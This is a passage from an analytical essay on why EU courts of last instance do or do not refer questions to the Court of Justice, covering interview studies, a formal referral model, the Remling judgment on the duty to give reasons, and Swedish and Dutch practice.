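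Perhaps a handful of wrong answers in nine years is not an alarming record for a country's highest courts, especially as they sent 39 references in that time and openly called an answer obvious in only 17 cases. But a single wrong answer from a supreme court can mislead lower courts for years. Those 17 cases also leave out refusals of leave to appeal and questions that judges settled without comment, where most of the mistakes could be.

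Checking whether the Court of Justice has since ruled on the same points as the 17 judgments could narrow the range. It would reveal some wrong answers but miss those on points that never reached the Court.

### Cases that an Irish majority wanted to keep

Ireland offers the best evidence that a supreme court can take *CILFIT* seriously. Krommendijk studied all Irish decisions to refer from 2013 to 2018, searched for decisions not to refer, and conducted 28 interviews, including with five Supreme Court judges. He concluded that the Supreme Court, the Court of Appeal and the High Court had applied *CILFIT* "rather faithfully", although the last two usually have no duty to refer. The Supreme Court made 18 references from 2012 to 2018, up from eight from 2000 to 2011. One of its judges thought it possibly refers too many cases, and that the Court of Justice would be swamped if every country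 were as loyal.

Some of the increase has other causes, such as more litigation about EU law. Irish courts also could not refer questions about European arrest warrants until December 2014, and these later became one of their most frequent subjects. The conclusion about faithfulness depends partly on what judges said about their own court. But lower court judges and other interviewees confirmed that the Supreme Court was willing to refer, and its judges described a practice that supports their account. If one or two of the five judges hearing a case feel strongly that it needs a reference, the court is supposed to make one, even if the majority disagrees.

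This practice has produced a very rare set of cases in which the Court of Justice answered questions that the majority of a supreme court did not want to refer. In at least three of them, its answer differed from the majority's view. These were *D.*, about child protection, *Farrell*, and *Grace and Sweetman*, an environmental dispute. After *D.*, an Irish judge acknowledged that the ruling differed from the view in the order for reference. Without the minority, the supreme court would have decided all three cases without a reference and, by the Court of Justice's standard, wrongly.

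Krommendijk doesn't say how many references the majority opposed in total. All three cases date from the period in which the Supreme Court made 18 references, so the majority opposed at most 18 and was wrong in at least one in six of the cases it wanted to decide without a reference. If it opposed only six, it was wrong in half. But these cases were disputed, and the rate should be lower when all five judges agree that an answer is obvious, so the Irish figures can't replace Petrić's as a general error rate. They do show that experienced judges can be wrong to think a reference unnecessary, and that a colleague's dissent is a useful warning. According to Krommendijk, the surprises made the Irish judges more careful in later cases.

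Several judges on the highest Dutch administrative courts told Krommendijk that a question need not be referred to the Court of Justice if it is 75 to 80% clear. Even if these judges judge their own certainty perfectly, they will be wrong in a fifth to a quarter of cases at that threshold. Their overall error rate would be lower, because many of the questions they decide themselves will be much clearer than that. But it is hard to say there is no reasonable doubt when the chance of being wrong is one in five, so a court that follows this rule overuses acte clair in borderline cases even when its answers are right.

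## Why judges refer or decline

Supreme courts decide some doubtful questions of EU law themselves and refer others that they could have answered. To find out why, researchers have mostly asked the judges. Krommendijk's *National Courts and Preliminary References to the Court of Justice* (2021) combines a study of judgments with 88 interviews: 54 in the Netherlands, 28 in Ireland and six in the United Kingdom. The UK Supreme Court did not let Krommendijk interview its serving judges, so he spoke to three former ones and three practising lawyers. Jaremba and Kappé's *The Unfolding Story of Judicial Dialogue in the EU* (2024) analyses interviews with six judges and four legal staff at Belgium's Constitutional Court, Court of Cassation and Council of State.

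Seven of the ten Belgian judges said they refer because EU law obliges them to, and two said nothing else counts. Most of the Dutch Supreme Court judges also called the duty essential. Judges could be expected to say this, but some have also acted on the duty when it was inconvenient. The Irish Supreme Court once referred a dispute about building materials although its judges expected the Court of Justice to agree with them and knew the delay would hurt the housing company involved. A respected academic had written that there might be a conflict with EU law, and the judges felt they could not rule that out.

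The Belgian interviewees also gave other reasons, such as delay and cost. They said these are almost never decisive on their own, but affect how strictly they read the duty to refer.

### Delay, workload and the people in the case

One Belgian judge thought the length of the reference procedure was perhaps the most important consideration, and a reason to read the *CILFIT* conditions flexibly. Some Dutch courts have acted on the same concern. In 2016 the Dutch Council of State had to decide how closely judges should review the government's view that an asylum seeker's story is not credible. It acknowledged that the relevant EU directive gave no definitive answer and that the Court of Justice had not clarified the point. It still decided the question without a reference, because a reference would have put a very large number of asylum cases on hold. The Criminal Chamber of the Dutch Supreme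 Court gave a similar reason in 2015, when it ruled on suspects' right to a lawyer during police questioning.

Other judges hardly care about delay. Several Irish appeal judges firmly denied that it influenced them, partly because getting a hearing at their own Court of Appeal could take two years. A Dutch tax judge told Krommendijk that "here we have all the time in the world". The difference depends largely on how many of a court's cases involve EU law. The Civil Chamber of the Dutch Supreme Court hears about 500 cases a year, and its judges estimate that a tenth involve EU law. At the Dutch Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal the estimate is 80%, and its judges consider it unworkable to refer every doubt.

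Judges are generally more willing to refer a question that affects many cases, but Krommendijk found a tipping point beyond which they become less willing, because too many cases would have to wait. If he is right, courts may withhold some of the questions that matter most. In one exception, the Dutch Council of State referred a question about nitrogen pollution near protected nature sites despite the economic stakes, and the answer eventually halted many building, farming and infrastructure projects.

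Concern for the parties can also discourage a reference. *Why passive?* (Leijon and Glavina, 2022) reports that Croatian, Slovenian and Swedish judges all gave this reason. An Irish judge would not refer if the parties could not afford it. In a 2016 case about children in care, the UK Supreme Court accepted that one point was not acte clair, but it assumed an answer instead of referring the question because the proceedings had already taken far too long.

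Even a successful reference may not help the applicant. A Dutch lower court referred the case of an asylum seeker, Ghezelbash, and migration lawyers generally welcomed the Court of Justice's ruling. The lower court then decided in his favour, but the Council of State overturned its decision. Another Dutch judge said they would never have referred the case because the outcome was too uncertain for the applicant.

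The parties can also make a court more likely to refer. Some Belgian interviewees said they were more inclined to do so when a party insisted, and one judge said the same about a threat to sue the state for damages.

### Too little knowledge, or a great deal of confidence

Croatian and Slovenian judges told Leijon and Glavina that they lacked the knowledge and resources to refer. Judges in all three countries also wanted to protect their reputations. A Belgian judge said that nobody wants to lose face in Luxembourg over a "silly question". Belgian judges feel they have asked one when the Court of Justice replies with a short order, or points to an earlier ruling and asks whether they still want an answer. A judge who knows little EU law may therefore miss a question, or notice it and be too embarrassed to ask.

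Knowing EU law well can also lead judges to refer less. One former UK Supreme Court judge called the court "quite a confident jurisdiction" and said it did not need to refer when it was sufficiently sure what the Court of Justice would decide. The same judge thought that some foreign courts treat the Court of Justice "as if it is their godfather". Lord Mance, another former Supreme Court judge, warned that judges learn to make up their own minds and that this can give them a dangerous certainty.

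Judges' confidence in their own reading of EU law has sometimes been justified. In *Three Rivers*, a case about compensation for depositors after a bank collapse, the House of Lords interpreted EU law without a reference, although the questions were far from clear. The Court of Justice later adopted the same interpretation in a German case. Even so, the House of Lords overused acte clair if it had reasonable doubts when it ruled.

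### Control of national law

Some judges decline to refer a question because they fear how the Court of Justice will answer it. In *HS2* (2014), opponents of a planned high-speed railway argued that an EU directive required the British government to assess the railway's environmental impact. The directive exempts projects that a parliament adopts by legislation, and the parties disputed whether the railway qualified. A British Advocate General at the Court of Justice had suggested that national courts should check whether the legislative process was adequate, which in the United Kingdom would have conflicted with parliamentary sovereignty.

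The UK Supreme Court declared the answer clear and did not refer the question. One of its former judges told Krommendijk that there was no doubt about the law, only about what the Court of Justice might say. But under *CILFIT*, a judge who suspects that the Court of Justice would disagree has enough doubt to trigger the duty to refer.

Bad experiences can strengthen this reluctance. In *West Tankers*, the House of Lords asked whether English courts could still order firms not to sue abroad in breach of an arbitration agreement, and made clear that it hoped they could. The Court of Justice said no, and English judges felt they had lost an important way to support arbitration in London. A Belgian judge said of references in general that you know what you put in, "but God knows what comes out".

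Protecting national interests can also be a reason to refer. A judge at the Belgian Constitutional Court pointed out that if that court adopts a costly reading of EU law, only Belgium has to pay, but if the Court of Justice adopts it, every member state is equally affected. The Tax Chamber of the Dutch Supreme Court refers readily partly to keep control over lower courts, which might otherwise refer questions themselves.

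### The Nordic explanation

Marlene Wind, a Danish political scientist, and her colleagues traced Nordic courts' reluctance to refer cases to their countries' political tradition. In a majoritarian democracy, the elected parliament has the last word, and judges rarely review its laws. Such judges may hesitate to involve a foreign court that could set aside parliament's decisions. *HS2* fits this account well. It comes from the United Kingdom, which also has a weak tradition of judicial review.

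The numbers for the Nordic countries fit the theory less well. Krommendijk sorted member states by references per million inhabitants from 2009 to 2015. Sweden was in the lowest group, but so were Italy, Spain and France, which have prominent constitutional courts. Denmark and Finland were in the middle group with Germany. Statistical studies also disagree about whether majoritarian democracies refer less. These figures give the theory little support, though they can't rule it out, since Danish courts might refer even more with a different tradition.

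The theory also does not match what Swedish judges say and do. They shared three motives with Croatian and Slovenian judges: the rules did not require a reference, they wanted to protect the parties, and they feared for their reputations. Deference to parliament was not among these shared motives. Nilsson also found that many Swedish references came from judges acting on their own initiative, which is hard to explain if their tradition makes them passive.

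Many references do not challenge national legislation. Of 98 references by supreme administrative courts in ten member states, only 36 concerned whether national law was compatible with EU law. Deference to the legislature may explain why courts don't refer some sensitive questions, but it can't explain why a court decides for itself which customs heading covers a loudspeaker.

### Lawyers who write the questions

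In the standard history of European law, told by the legal scholar Joseph Weiler and the political scientist Karen Alter, lower courts embraced references because these gave them power over governments and higher courts at home. Pavone disputes this in *The Ghostwriters* (2022), arguing that most judges resisted European law and that a small group of "Euro-lawyers" pushed them into using it. These lawyers looked for clients willing to break national laws that conflicted with European ones, lobbied the judges, and drafted their references. The book's opening chapter, *Politics of Ghostwriting Lawyers*, attributes the judges' resistance to heavy workloads, poor training in European law and career pressures within the national judiciary.

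Pavone's book attributes 60 of the 89 Italian references from 1964 to 1980 to four lawyers, one of them a former judge of the Court of Justice. Lawyers also engineered the electricity bill dispute in *Costa v ENEL*, according to a review of the book in Frontiers of Socio-Legal Studies. A country's early references may therefore show more about a few lawyers than about its judges.

In technical fields, lawyers still influence whether judges refer. A Belgian judge said that in public procurement, if the lawyers do not identify a problem of EU law, there probably isn't one. That may be true where the lawyers are specialists. Elsewhere the assumption would be risky, because a court that relies on the parties to raise problems of EU law will miss any they overlook.

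### Referring to gain strength against the government

A court may also refer a question because it expects the government to ignore a national judgment. In 2018 the Polish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice about a new disciplinary chamber for judges. The government had already defied some of the Polish court's rulings, and a judgment from the Court of Justice seemed harder to ignore.

Krehbiel and Cheruvu (2020), in *Can International Courts Enhance Domestic Judicial Review?*, built a formal model of this motive. It is a game between a court that wants to rule in favour of EU law and a government that wants to keep a national policy:

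1. The court decides whether to refer. A reference costs it ε in time and effort.
2. The court rules for EU law or for the government. If it rules for the government, the game ends and the government keeps its policy, which is worth α to it.
3. If the court has ruled for EU law, the government complies or defies the ruling. Compliance is worth λ to the court, while defiance damages the court's authority. A government that defies the ruling keeps α but pays a political price, which is β if the court did not refer and κ if it did.

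The solution comes from working backwards. The government defies a ruling if it values the policy more than what it would lose by defying the ruling. A court that foresees defiance rules for the government to avoid being damaged by it. This leaves five possible outcomes.

| Condition | What the court does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| α is below both β and κ | Rules for EU law without a reference | The government would comply anyway |
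| α is above both β and κ | Rules for the government without a reference | The government would defy even a referred ruling |
| κ < α < β | Rules for EU law without a reference | A reference would make defiance cheaper |
| β < α < κ and ε > λ | Rules for the government without a reference | A reference would secure compliance but costs the court too much |
| β < α < κ and ε < λ | Refers, then rules for EU law | A reference secures compliance and is worth its cost |

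Suppose the policy is worth 5 to the government, and the government would lose 3 by defying a ruling made without a reference and 8 by defying one made after a reference. It would defy the first ruling but obey the second. If compliance is worth 4 to the court and the burden of referring is 1, the court gains 3 by referring. If the burden were 6, the court would give in to the government. The burden can be considerable. An Italian judge told Pavone that a reference "is like writing ten judgments".

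In this model, the national court never doubts what EU law means, and the Court of Justice is not a player, so its answer cannot surprise the national court. The model can explain why a court would refer a question whose answer it already knows, but not how courts deal with doubt, which is what acte clair is about.

Krehbiel and Cheruvu tested the model on 689 national cases on EU law from 1998 and 1999, of which courts had referred 204. The cases came from six fields, including agriculture, taxation and consumer rights. Nobody can directly observe how much a government would lose by defying a ruling, so they used opinion polls instead. Where the public wants the EU to make decisions in a field, a government that defies a pro-EU ruling risks losing votes, so the national court has less need of help from the Court of Justice. The model therefore predicts fewer references as public support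 for EU decision-making rises.

The results agreed with this prediction. As net support rose from −6 to 31 percentage points (the middle half of the cases), the estimated probability of a reference fell from 41% to 17%. In countries where people trusted the Court of Justice, it fell from 50% to 16%, but where trust was low, it fell only from 26% to 18%. The smaller fall also fits the model, because a distrusted court has little authority to lend. The effect was stronger in lower courts than in the highest ones.

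This evidence is suggestive but fragile. The basic effect is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The analysis controls for every combination of country and policy field, so the estimate depends on how opinion changed within each combination over two years, and those changes were probably much smaller than 37 points. The database is also incomplete. Courts had referred 30% of the cases in it, compared with 8% of the explicit decisions that Nilsson found in Sweden, so it probably leaves out many refusals.

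The Belgian interviews give the theory limited support. One member of the legal staff said that the Constitutional Court sometimes refers so that it can tell the government it had no choice but to strike down a law. Others at the three courts did not confirm this.

### Sparing Luxembourg, and what Luxembourg wants

Some judges say they refer fewer questions to limit the Court of Justice's workload. Leijon and Glavina heard this from Swedish judges but not from Croatian or Slovenian ones, and Belgian, Dutch and British judges have also said it. A Dutch judge said the Court would be overburdened if all judges in the EU referred as often as the Dutch. Krommendijk thinks this concern is probably partly sincere and partly an excuse for judges who would rather decide alone.

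The Court of Justice has an interest in keeping its caseload manageable. One British judge said the Court had sent an "unofficial message" to refer only when really necessary. Another thought the Court would be surprised if anyone took *CILFIT* literally.

In a 1984 article on the Court's "acte clair strategy", the Danish legal scholar Hjalte Rasmussen argued that *CILFIT* only appeared to be a concession. He suspected that the Court accepted the doctrine in name, which pleased the supreme courts that already used it, but attached strict conditions to make those courts more cautious about deciding alone.

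The strictness of the conditions supports this reading, but the later pattern of references does not clearly do so. Supreme courts overtook courts of first instance in references only around 2000. Glavina (2020), in *Judicial Hierarchy in the Preliminary Ruling Procedure*, points out that the treaty's wording cannot explain such a late rise because it had not changed. The *CILFIT* conditions had not changed either, so they cannot explain it. The Court's aims may have changed as its caseload grew. A strict test that it seldom enforces now suits it rather well, because it can insist on the duty to refer in principle without receiving every question the test would require. We cannot establish whether the judges of 1982 planned this, because they deliberated in secret.

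### Missed, misjudged or avoided

A court that wrongly fails to refer may have missed a question of EU law, been wrongly sure of the answer, or had doubts and preferred not to ask. Better training or better lawyers would help courts notice such questions, and contrary arguments or a dissenting colleague might lead a wrongly confident court to doubt its answer. These measures would do little about a court that already knows it has doubts.

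Avoidance is easiest to prove when judges admit it. In *Abbey National* (2009), a case about bank charges, Lord Phillips of the UK Supreme Court did not find the answer clear but thought a reference inappropriate. The Dutch Council of State was similarly open in the asylum case. These admissions show that avoidance happens, but not how common it is, because a court that wants to avoid a reference can write that the answer is clear.

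We can see false certainty when a court considers a question, dismisses it and later turns out to be wrong. In 2015 the English Court of Appeal heard a case about a child in the care of guardians under Algerian law. Lord Justice Laws saw no force "whatever" in asking the Court of Justice whether the child was a "family member". The UK Supreme Court later asked, and the Court of Justice's answer went against him. The Court of Appeal had no duty to refer the question, but judges who have that duty can make the same mistake.

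The outcome of a case alone does not show why a court declined to refer. The Dutch Supreme Court once decided, without a reference, whether a person who does all of a company's work in the company's name must be treated as a separate taxpayer for VAT. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal later referred that question, and it became clear that the Supreme Court had made an embarrassing error. The error does not show whether its judges had considered a reference and felt sure of the answer, or had never thought of referring.

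Unnoticed questions are the hardest to study, because judges cannot tell an interviewer about something they missed. Krommendijk looked for them in cases that legal scholars had criticised, and in lower-court decisions on questions that a higher court later referred. The first method works only if an outsider notices the question, and the second cannot reveal what a supreme court missed in its own final judgment, because no higher national court will review it. When a party requests a referral in writing, the judges know of the question, and nearly all the recorded Swedish decisions involved such a request.

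Interviews are also a poor way to distinguish false certainty from avoidance, because judges may reconstruct their motives afterwards or prefer not to admit that they acted strategically. Krommendijk therefore asked about specific recent cases and, where he could, questioned several judges from the same panel. Some of them retreated from their first, more flattering accounts. But even an honest judge may not know which of the two explains the decision, since someone who badly wants to finish a case, or to keep the Court of Justice out of it, will find it easier to feel sure. The Belgian interviewees described something close to this when they said that delay and cost influence how they interpret the duty to refer.

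The Irish cases in which a minority insisted on a reference come closer to separating judges' certainty about the answer from their unwillingness to wait for it, because they show what the majority thought before the Court of Justice contradicted it. Even in these cases, a judge could have voted against referring for either reason or both.

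## The duty to give reasons for not referring

European courts have mostly left courts of last instance to decide whether to refer, and have focused on making them explain any decision not to. Nobody can observe how sure a judge felt, so a written explanation gives others something to check. Sweden made giving reasons a legal duty in 2006. The European Court of Human Rights developed a similar duty from 2011, and the Court of Justice adopted its own in 2021. In March 2026 the Court of Justice ruled that a standard phrase does not satisfy its duty to give reasons.

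### An answer for parties who asked

The Strasbourg court, which is not an EU court, applies the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 6(1) of the Convention guarantees a fair trial in civil and criminal cases, but this does not include a right to a reference. Nilsson recounts in *Why National Courts Must Explain Non-Referral* that the Convention's supervisory bodies have nevertheless accepted since 1993 that an arbitrary refusal to refer can make a trial unfair.

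In *Ullens de Schooten and Rezabek v Belgium* (2011), the Strasbourg court said that a refusal to refer is arbitrary if the rules allow no exception, if the national court relies on a ground that the rules do not recognise, or if it fails to give proper reasons. Later cases have mostly been about missing or inadequate reasons.

In *Dhahbi v Italy* (2014), the Strasbourg court found a violation because an Italian court of last instance had not responded at all to a request for a reference. Nobody could tell from the Italian court's judgment whether its judges considered the question irrelevant, clear or already answered, or had ignored it.

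Naming one of the exceptions is not always enough either. In *Baltic Master v Lithuania* (2019), a company made a very specific request for a reference, and the Lithuanian court replied that the answer was obvious but did not explain why. In *Sanofi Pasteur v France* (2020), the French court answered a precisely worded request by saying that no reference was needed. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation in both cases. Nilsson lists seven such judgments between 2014 and 2023, against six countries.

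The standard is still modest. In *Baydar v the Netherlands* (2018), the Strasbourg court accepted that the Dutch Supreme Court could dismiss an appeal in a few standard words, citing the law that allows it to do so, if the appeal raised no legal issue of fundamental importance. The Strasbourg court also accepts a brief refusal if the reasons are apparent from the rest of the judgment or from the lower court's decision. It doesn't examine whether the national court understood EU law, so a supreme court that wrongly calls an answer obvious still complies with the Convention if it explains itself properly.

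The biggest limit on this duty is that it applies only if a party asked for a reference. The Strasbourg court confirmed this in *Gondert v Germany* on 16 December 2025. Courts give reasons to show the parties that they were heard, so a party who never asked for a reference cannot expect to learn why there was none. The Strasbourg court can apply this condition very strictly. In *Somorjai v Hungary* (2018), the proper interpretation of EU law was the main issue before the last court, but the applicant's complaint failed because he had not expressly requested a reference there, a result two dissenting judges called formalistic.

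This condition makes sense as part of the right to a fair trial, but it fits badly with the duty to refer, which does not depend on a party's request. Public authorities cannot complain to the Strasbourg court, though in Sweden they are the third most common kind of party to request a reference.

### From Strasbourg to Luxembourg

The Court of Justice took up the idea in paragraph 51 of *Consorzio*. If a court of last instance relies on one of the *CILFIT* exceptions, its reasons must show that the exception applies. The Court derived this duty from Article 267 read together with Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 47 resembles the Convention's right to a fair trial but applies across all of EU law. Bobek had proposed a duty to give "adequate" reasons, but the Court left that word out. *KUBERA* extended the duty to refusals of leave to appeal. Neither judgment settled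 whether a stock phrase is enough, or whether a court must give reasons when nobody has asked for a reference.

Both points came up in a Dutch dispute over a residence permit, which led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-767/23 Remling* (2026). A.M., a Moroccan man whose wife and children are Dutch and live in the Netherlands, applied there for a permit. The authorities refused in October 2019 because he already had one in Spain. The District Court dismissed his challenge because it read *Chavez-Vilchez* (2017), a Court of Justice ruling on the residence rights of a parent whose child is an EU citizen, as requiring A.M. to prove that his children had no right to live in Spain and could not obtain one.

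A.M. appealed to the Council of State. He argued that the District Court had misread *Chavez-Vilchez*, that Dutch courts disagreed about who had to prove what, and that the Council of State should refer the question to the Court of Justice. The Council of State thought the existing case law gave a clear answer and intended to dismiss the appeal with a standard three-sentence text. The text states, in substance, that the appeal does not succeed, that no further reasons are necessary, and that the appeal raises no question whose answer matters for the uniformity or development of the law or for legal protection in general. Dutch immigration law expressly allows this, but the Council of State was unsure whether *Consorzio* did too, so it asked the Court of Justice.

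The Council of State had practical reasons for wanting to keep the formula. Its immigration chamber gave 11,047 judgments on the merits from 2020 to 2023, and 85% of them, or about 2,350 a year, had only summary reasons. Many appeals included a request for a reference, and some of those requests gave no reasons. The legislature had also allowed everyone in an immigration case to appeal, on the understanding that the Council of State could concentrate on the cases that mattered for the law. The judges stressed that a foreign national already receives a full judgment from the District Court, and that they examine every appeal fully even when the written judgment does not show it.

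Thirteen judges of the Court of Justice ruled on 24 March 2026 that the formula was not enough. A court that says only that the conditions for a summary dismissal are met has not explained why it may decide without a reference. It must set out "specifically and concretely" why one of the three exceptions applies. Member states may still let their courts give short judgments, but these must include that explanation.

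The Court also dropped the Strasbourg condition, so a party triggers the duty to give reasons by relying on EU law, whether or not it asks for a reference. The duty also applies if no party mentions EU law but the national court has the power or the obligation to raise the point itself. Nilsson had argued for such a rule before the judgment, reasoning that the parties may have no interest in a reference, or may not know about the duty, while the public still has an interest in uniform law.

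A court still doesn't have to go through the *CILFIT* exceptions in one situation, when it rejects an appeal as inadmissible on grounds specific to its own procedure, as in *Aquino*. The title of the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *A national court or tribunal of last instance must always give reasons* (2026), is therefore slightly too broad. The Council of State had suggested treating summary dismissals like inadmissible appeals, but the Court refused. The distinction is reasonable, because a court that dismisses an appeal on its merits has taken a position on the EU rule.

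### How much a court has to write

The amount of explanation depends on the exception, and *Remling* is much more specific about this than *Consorzio* was.

| Situation | What the court of last instance must write |
|---|---|
| The lower court already explained why one of the exceptions applies | An express statement that it adopts those grounds |
| No possible answer could affect the outcome | As a rule, a short explanation is enough |
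| The Court of Justice has answered a materially identical question | A reference to that case law may be enough |
| Existing case law resolves the point, but the issues are not strictly identical | A fuller explanation may be necessary |
| The answer is obvious | As a rule, a fuller explanation, including why the court is convinced that the other last-instance courts and the Court of Justice would find it equally obvious |

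A national court that decides not to refer because the answer is obvious does not have to show in detail that all those other courts would interpret the law the same way. It must still address the features of EU law, the difficulty of interpreting it and the risk of conflicting decisions. Few supreme courts have done this.

The scale is sensible because it requires the fullest explanation where an outsider has the least to check. But it also gives a busy court a reason to prefer the exceptions that are easier to explain. A judge with a somewhat doubtful case can explain in two lines that the question is irrelevant, or cite a ruling that nearly fits, instead of showing that the answer is obvious. The Court anticipated part of this problem when it said that relying on a ruling on a different issue may call for a fuller explanation, but the national judge must first decide whether the issue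 is different.

In A.M.'s case, the Council of State believed that the case law had settled the matter, but citing *Chavez-Vilchez* would not be enough to answer him. He and the District Court disagreed about what that ruling means, and he said that Dutch courts also disagreed with each other about it. The Council of State would have to explain why his reading was wrong and, since *Consorzio* requires particular vigilance about conflicting decisions, why the disagreement among Dutch courts did not amount to reasonable doubt.

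Adopting the lower court's grounds, which looks like the easiest way to save time, works only if the lower court discussed the exceptions to the duty to refer. Lower courts usually have no such duty for questions of interpretation, so they have little reason to discuss the exceptions. The Council of State told the Court of Justice that the Council could use its summary formula even if the District Court had overlooked a request for a reference or rejected it without proper reasons. After *Remling*, the Council needs to supply the missing explanation itself.

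*The Duty to State Reasons after Remling (C-767/23)*, a commentary in the Italian journal *Eurojus*, criticises the Court for not saying how much detail makes reasons specific and concrete. The criticism is fair when a national court doesn't refer a question because the answer is obvious, since a "fuller" explanation could mean three sentences or three pages. It is less fair when the question is irrelevant or the Court has already decided the point, because a judge can work out roughly what to write from the Remling judgment.

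### The Netherlands after the judgment

The ruling affects more than immigration cases. The Dutch Supreme Court (Hoge Raad) has a similar power under Article 81 of the law on the organisation of the courts, and Strasbourg had approved its practice in *Baydar*. In 2025 its civil chamber rejected 180 appeals, 104 of them under Article 81. Hoge Raad (2026), a decision in the arbitration dispute between Devas and Antrix, shows the usual wording. The court said that the complaints could not succeed and that it need not explain why, because it did not have to answer any question important for the unity or development of the law. The court can still write this in a purely national dispute, but if a party relies on EU law, *Remling* requires the court to add why no reference was necessary.

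Sacha Prechal, a former judge of the Court of Justice, said before the ruling that she did not expect judges to have to explain everything in every case, since the procedure or the context could make the reason clear. The judgment is stricter and requires the reason to appear in the decision or in a lower court's grounds that the decision expressly adopts. Krommendijk told Courthouse News (*EU court raises the bar for avoiding referrals*) that the judgment was strikingly concise, given how long Dutch lawyers had argued about summary reasoning. A.M.'s lawyer, Ellen Gelok, expected the judgment to end standardised reasoning that ignores the details of a case. The Dutch justice ministry said it was assessing the consequences, and A.M.'s appeal went back to the Council of State.

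In October 2026 the Council of State announced a livestreamed public hearing, set for 27 October, on requests that it refer questions about the EU's Habitats Directive, which protects natural sites and species (Raad van State, *Livestream zitting over verzoeken om prejudiciële vragen over Europese Habitatrichtlijn*, 2026). A court that hears the parties on whether to refer has much better material for explaining its decision than one that deals with the request in private. But the Council of State had already referred an important question about nitrogen and nature protection well before *Remling*, so the hearing is weak evidence of the judgment's effect. Routine immigration appeals are a better test, because the old formula saved the most time there.

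### Sweden's earlier test

Sweden has much longer experience with a duty to give reasons. On 13 October 2004 the European Commission sent Sweden a reasoned opinion, the last formal step before it can take a member state to the Court of Justice. According to Nilsson, the Commission accused the two supreme courts of getting around their duty to refer by refusing leave to appeal. Because the courts did not explain those refusals, neither the parties nor the Commission could check whether the courts had complied.

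The Swedish parliament responded with a law, in force since 2006, that requires courts of last instance to give reasons for deciding not to refer. No other member state had such a law at the time. The Commission dropped the case, and supporters hoped the law would also lead to more references.

Bo Svensson, the former president of the Supreme Court, did not share that hope. In November 2004, when the law was only planned, he told Swedish Radio that written rules made no difference and that the court would "continue to act as it always has". The former justice minister Thomas Bodström agreed that nothing would change, but thought Sweden might avoid criticism.

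Svensson's prediction looks wrong about what courts write. Between 2013 and 2021, last-instance courts mostly relied on one of the three exceptions. In four cases they gave no reason after a party had asked for a reference, but they were then dismissing the case or sending it back to a lower court. In 2024 the Supreme Administrative Court described the failure to reject such a request explicitly as a formal procedural error. There is no similar count from before 2006, and the Strasbourg court began to require reasons in 2011, so the law may not fully explain this practice.

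The quality of the reasons is less impressive. The Supreme Court's usual statement, that EU law is clear or has been clarified, fits almost any case. Bernitz urged the courts to abandon it and state their actual grounds. Another formula is that the case has raised no question that casts doubt on the interpretation of EU law and calls for a reference. Nilsson found that courts copy it from judgment to judgment, and considers it muddled because a court that has seen no question of EU law can't also have found the answer clear.

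Some courts have given better reasons. In a dispute about a coaching position, a Swedish court compared the Swedish and English versions of the provisions and cited the Court of Justice ruling it relied on.

The law's effect on the decisions themselves is less clear. Last-instance courts made far more references between 2013 and 2021 than the Supreme Court had made before the complaint. But the later count covers all last-instance courts, and EU law affected more Swedish cases by then, so the same increase could have happened without the law.

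Refusals of leave to appeal, the original subject of the complaint, seem to have improved least. Sweden told ACA-Europe in 2023 that courts have more scope to give detailed reasons when they examine a case on the merits than when they refuse leave. The Commission had identified a real problem twenty years before *KUBERA*, but Sweden's remedy worked best for cases examined on the merits.

### Discipline or standard phrases

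The usual argument for written reasons is that writing them affects the decision as well as its presentation. A judge who tries to write down why no reference is necessary may find that the justification does not hold, and decide to refer after all. Nilsson takes this argument from the legal scholar Mathilde Cohen, and Tamara Ćapeta, the Advocate General in *Remling*, also made it.

This is plausible for a judge who is confident but wrong. To explain why courts abroad would find the answer equally obvious, the judge has to look for evidence, perhaps a foreign judgment or another language version, and that search can turn up a reason for doubt. But a judge who has doubts and wants to avoid a reference can look for the best available excuse, and a skilled lawyer will usually find one. The duty to give reasons doesn't prevent this, though it makes avoidance riskier, because a weak excuse is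 open to criticism and a strong one takes work. It helps least with questions that nobody noticed. *Remling* formally covers some of those, since it applies even when the parties don't mention EU law, but a court cannot explain its answer to a question it never saw. Nilsson expects that the Commission would also find such omissions very hard to detect.

However, courts have answered demands for reasons with sentences they can reuse. In 2016 Broberg and Fenger criticised refusals worded so abstractly that a court could reuse them in any case by changing a few words about the dispute. Fenger was one of the thirteen judges in *Remling*, which requires reasons that fit the particular case. Earlier case law had apparently not achieved this. When ACA-Europe asked the EU's supreme administrative courts in 2023 whether their reasons had become fuller since *Consorzio* and the recent Strasbourg judgments,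 only five of 27 said yes. France's answer was unclear, and the other 21 said no. Some of those 21 may already have been giving full reasons, but the surveys of their judgments make that unlikely for most.

The Netherlands was one of the five, even though the immigration chamber of its Council of State gave only summary reasons in 85% of its judgments from 2020 to 2023. Either the improvement was limited to other cases or the court judged its own practice too favourably.

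According to the commentary in *Eurojus*, *Remling* should lead courts to explain their refusals better, but not necessarily to refuse less often. The Swedish evidence supports this. If judges mostly decide first and write their reasons afterwards, requiring longer reasons will not make many more of them ask.

Giving reasons adds work, but the amount is easy to exaggerate. If all 2,350 or so summary judgments a year in the Dutch immigration chamber involved EU law, and each explanation took an extra hour, that would add about a year and a half of one person's full-time work, or more if several judges had to agree on every text. Many of these explanations could be short, because the question is irrelevant or the District Court has already dealt with it. The Council of State also said that it fully examines every appeal. If so, its judges already know why they are not referring and only have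 to write it down. If finding the reason would take much longer than writing it, the examination was probably less thorough than the court believed, at least on whether to refer.

The greater harm may be to the people who bring appeals. Dutch law gave everyone in an immigration case an appeal partly because the Council of State could dismiss most appeals in a few words. If handling them all becomes too much work, the legislature could restrict the right to appeal. Making people ask for leave to appeal would not help much, since under *KUBERA* courts must give reasons there too. Abolishing the second appeal for some cases would make the District Court the court of last instance in them. Its judges, who have had far less practice with the duty to refer, would then have to comply with it and explain every decision not to refer.

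## Review and sanctions when a court wrongly declines

If a supreme court wrongly declines to refer a question, the losing party cannot appeal to the Court of Justice, but it can sue the state for damages, complain to the European Commission or, in some countries, go to the constitutional court. It can also apply to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which mainly checks whether the national court explained its refusal.

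| Remedy | Who starts it | What they must prove | What success brings | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damages claim | The person who suffered the loss | A manifest breach of an EU rule that gives them rights, and a loss caused by it | Money from the state | Rarely succeeds |
| Infringement action | The Commission or another member state | That the court had a duty to refer and did not | A ruling against the state, with penalties possible later | At least two findings, in 2018 and 2024 |
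| Constitutional complaint | The losing party, in about a third of member states | Usually, an arbitrary or badly explained refusal | A new decision, sometimes with an order to refer | No figures |
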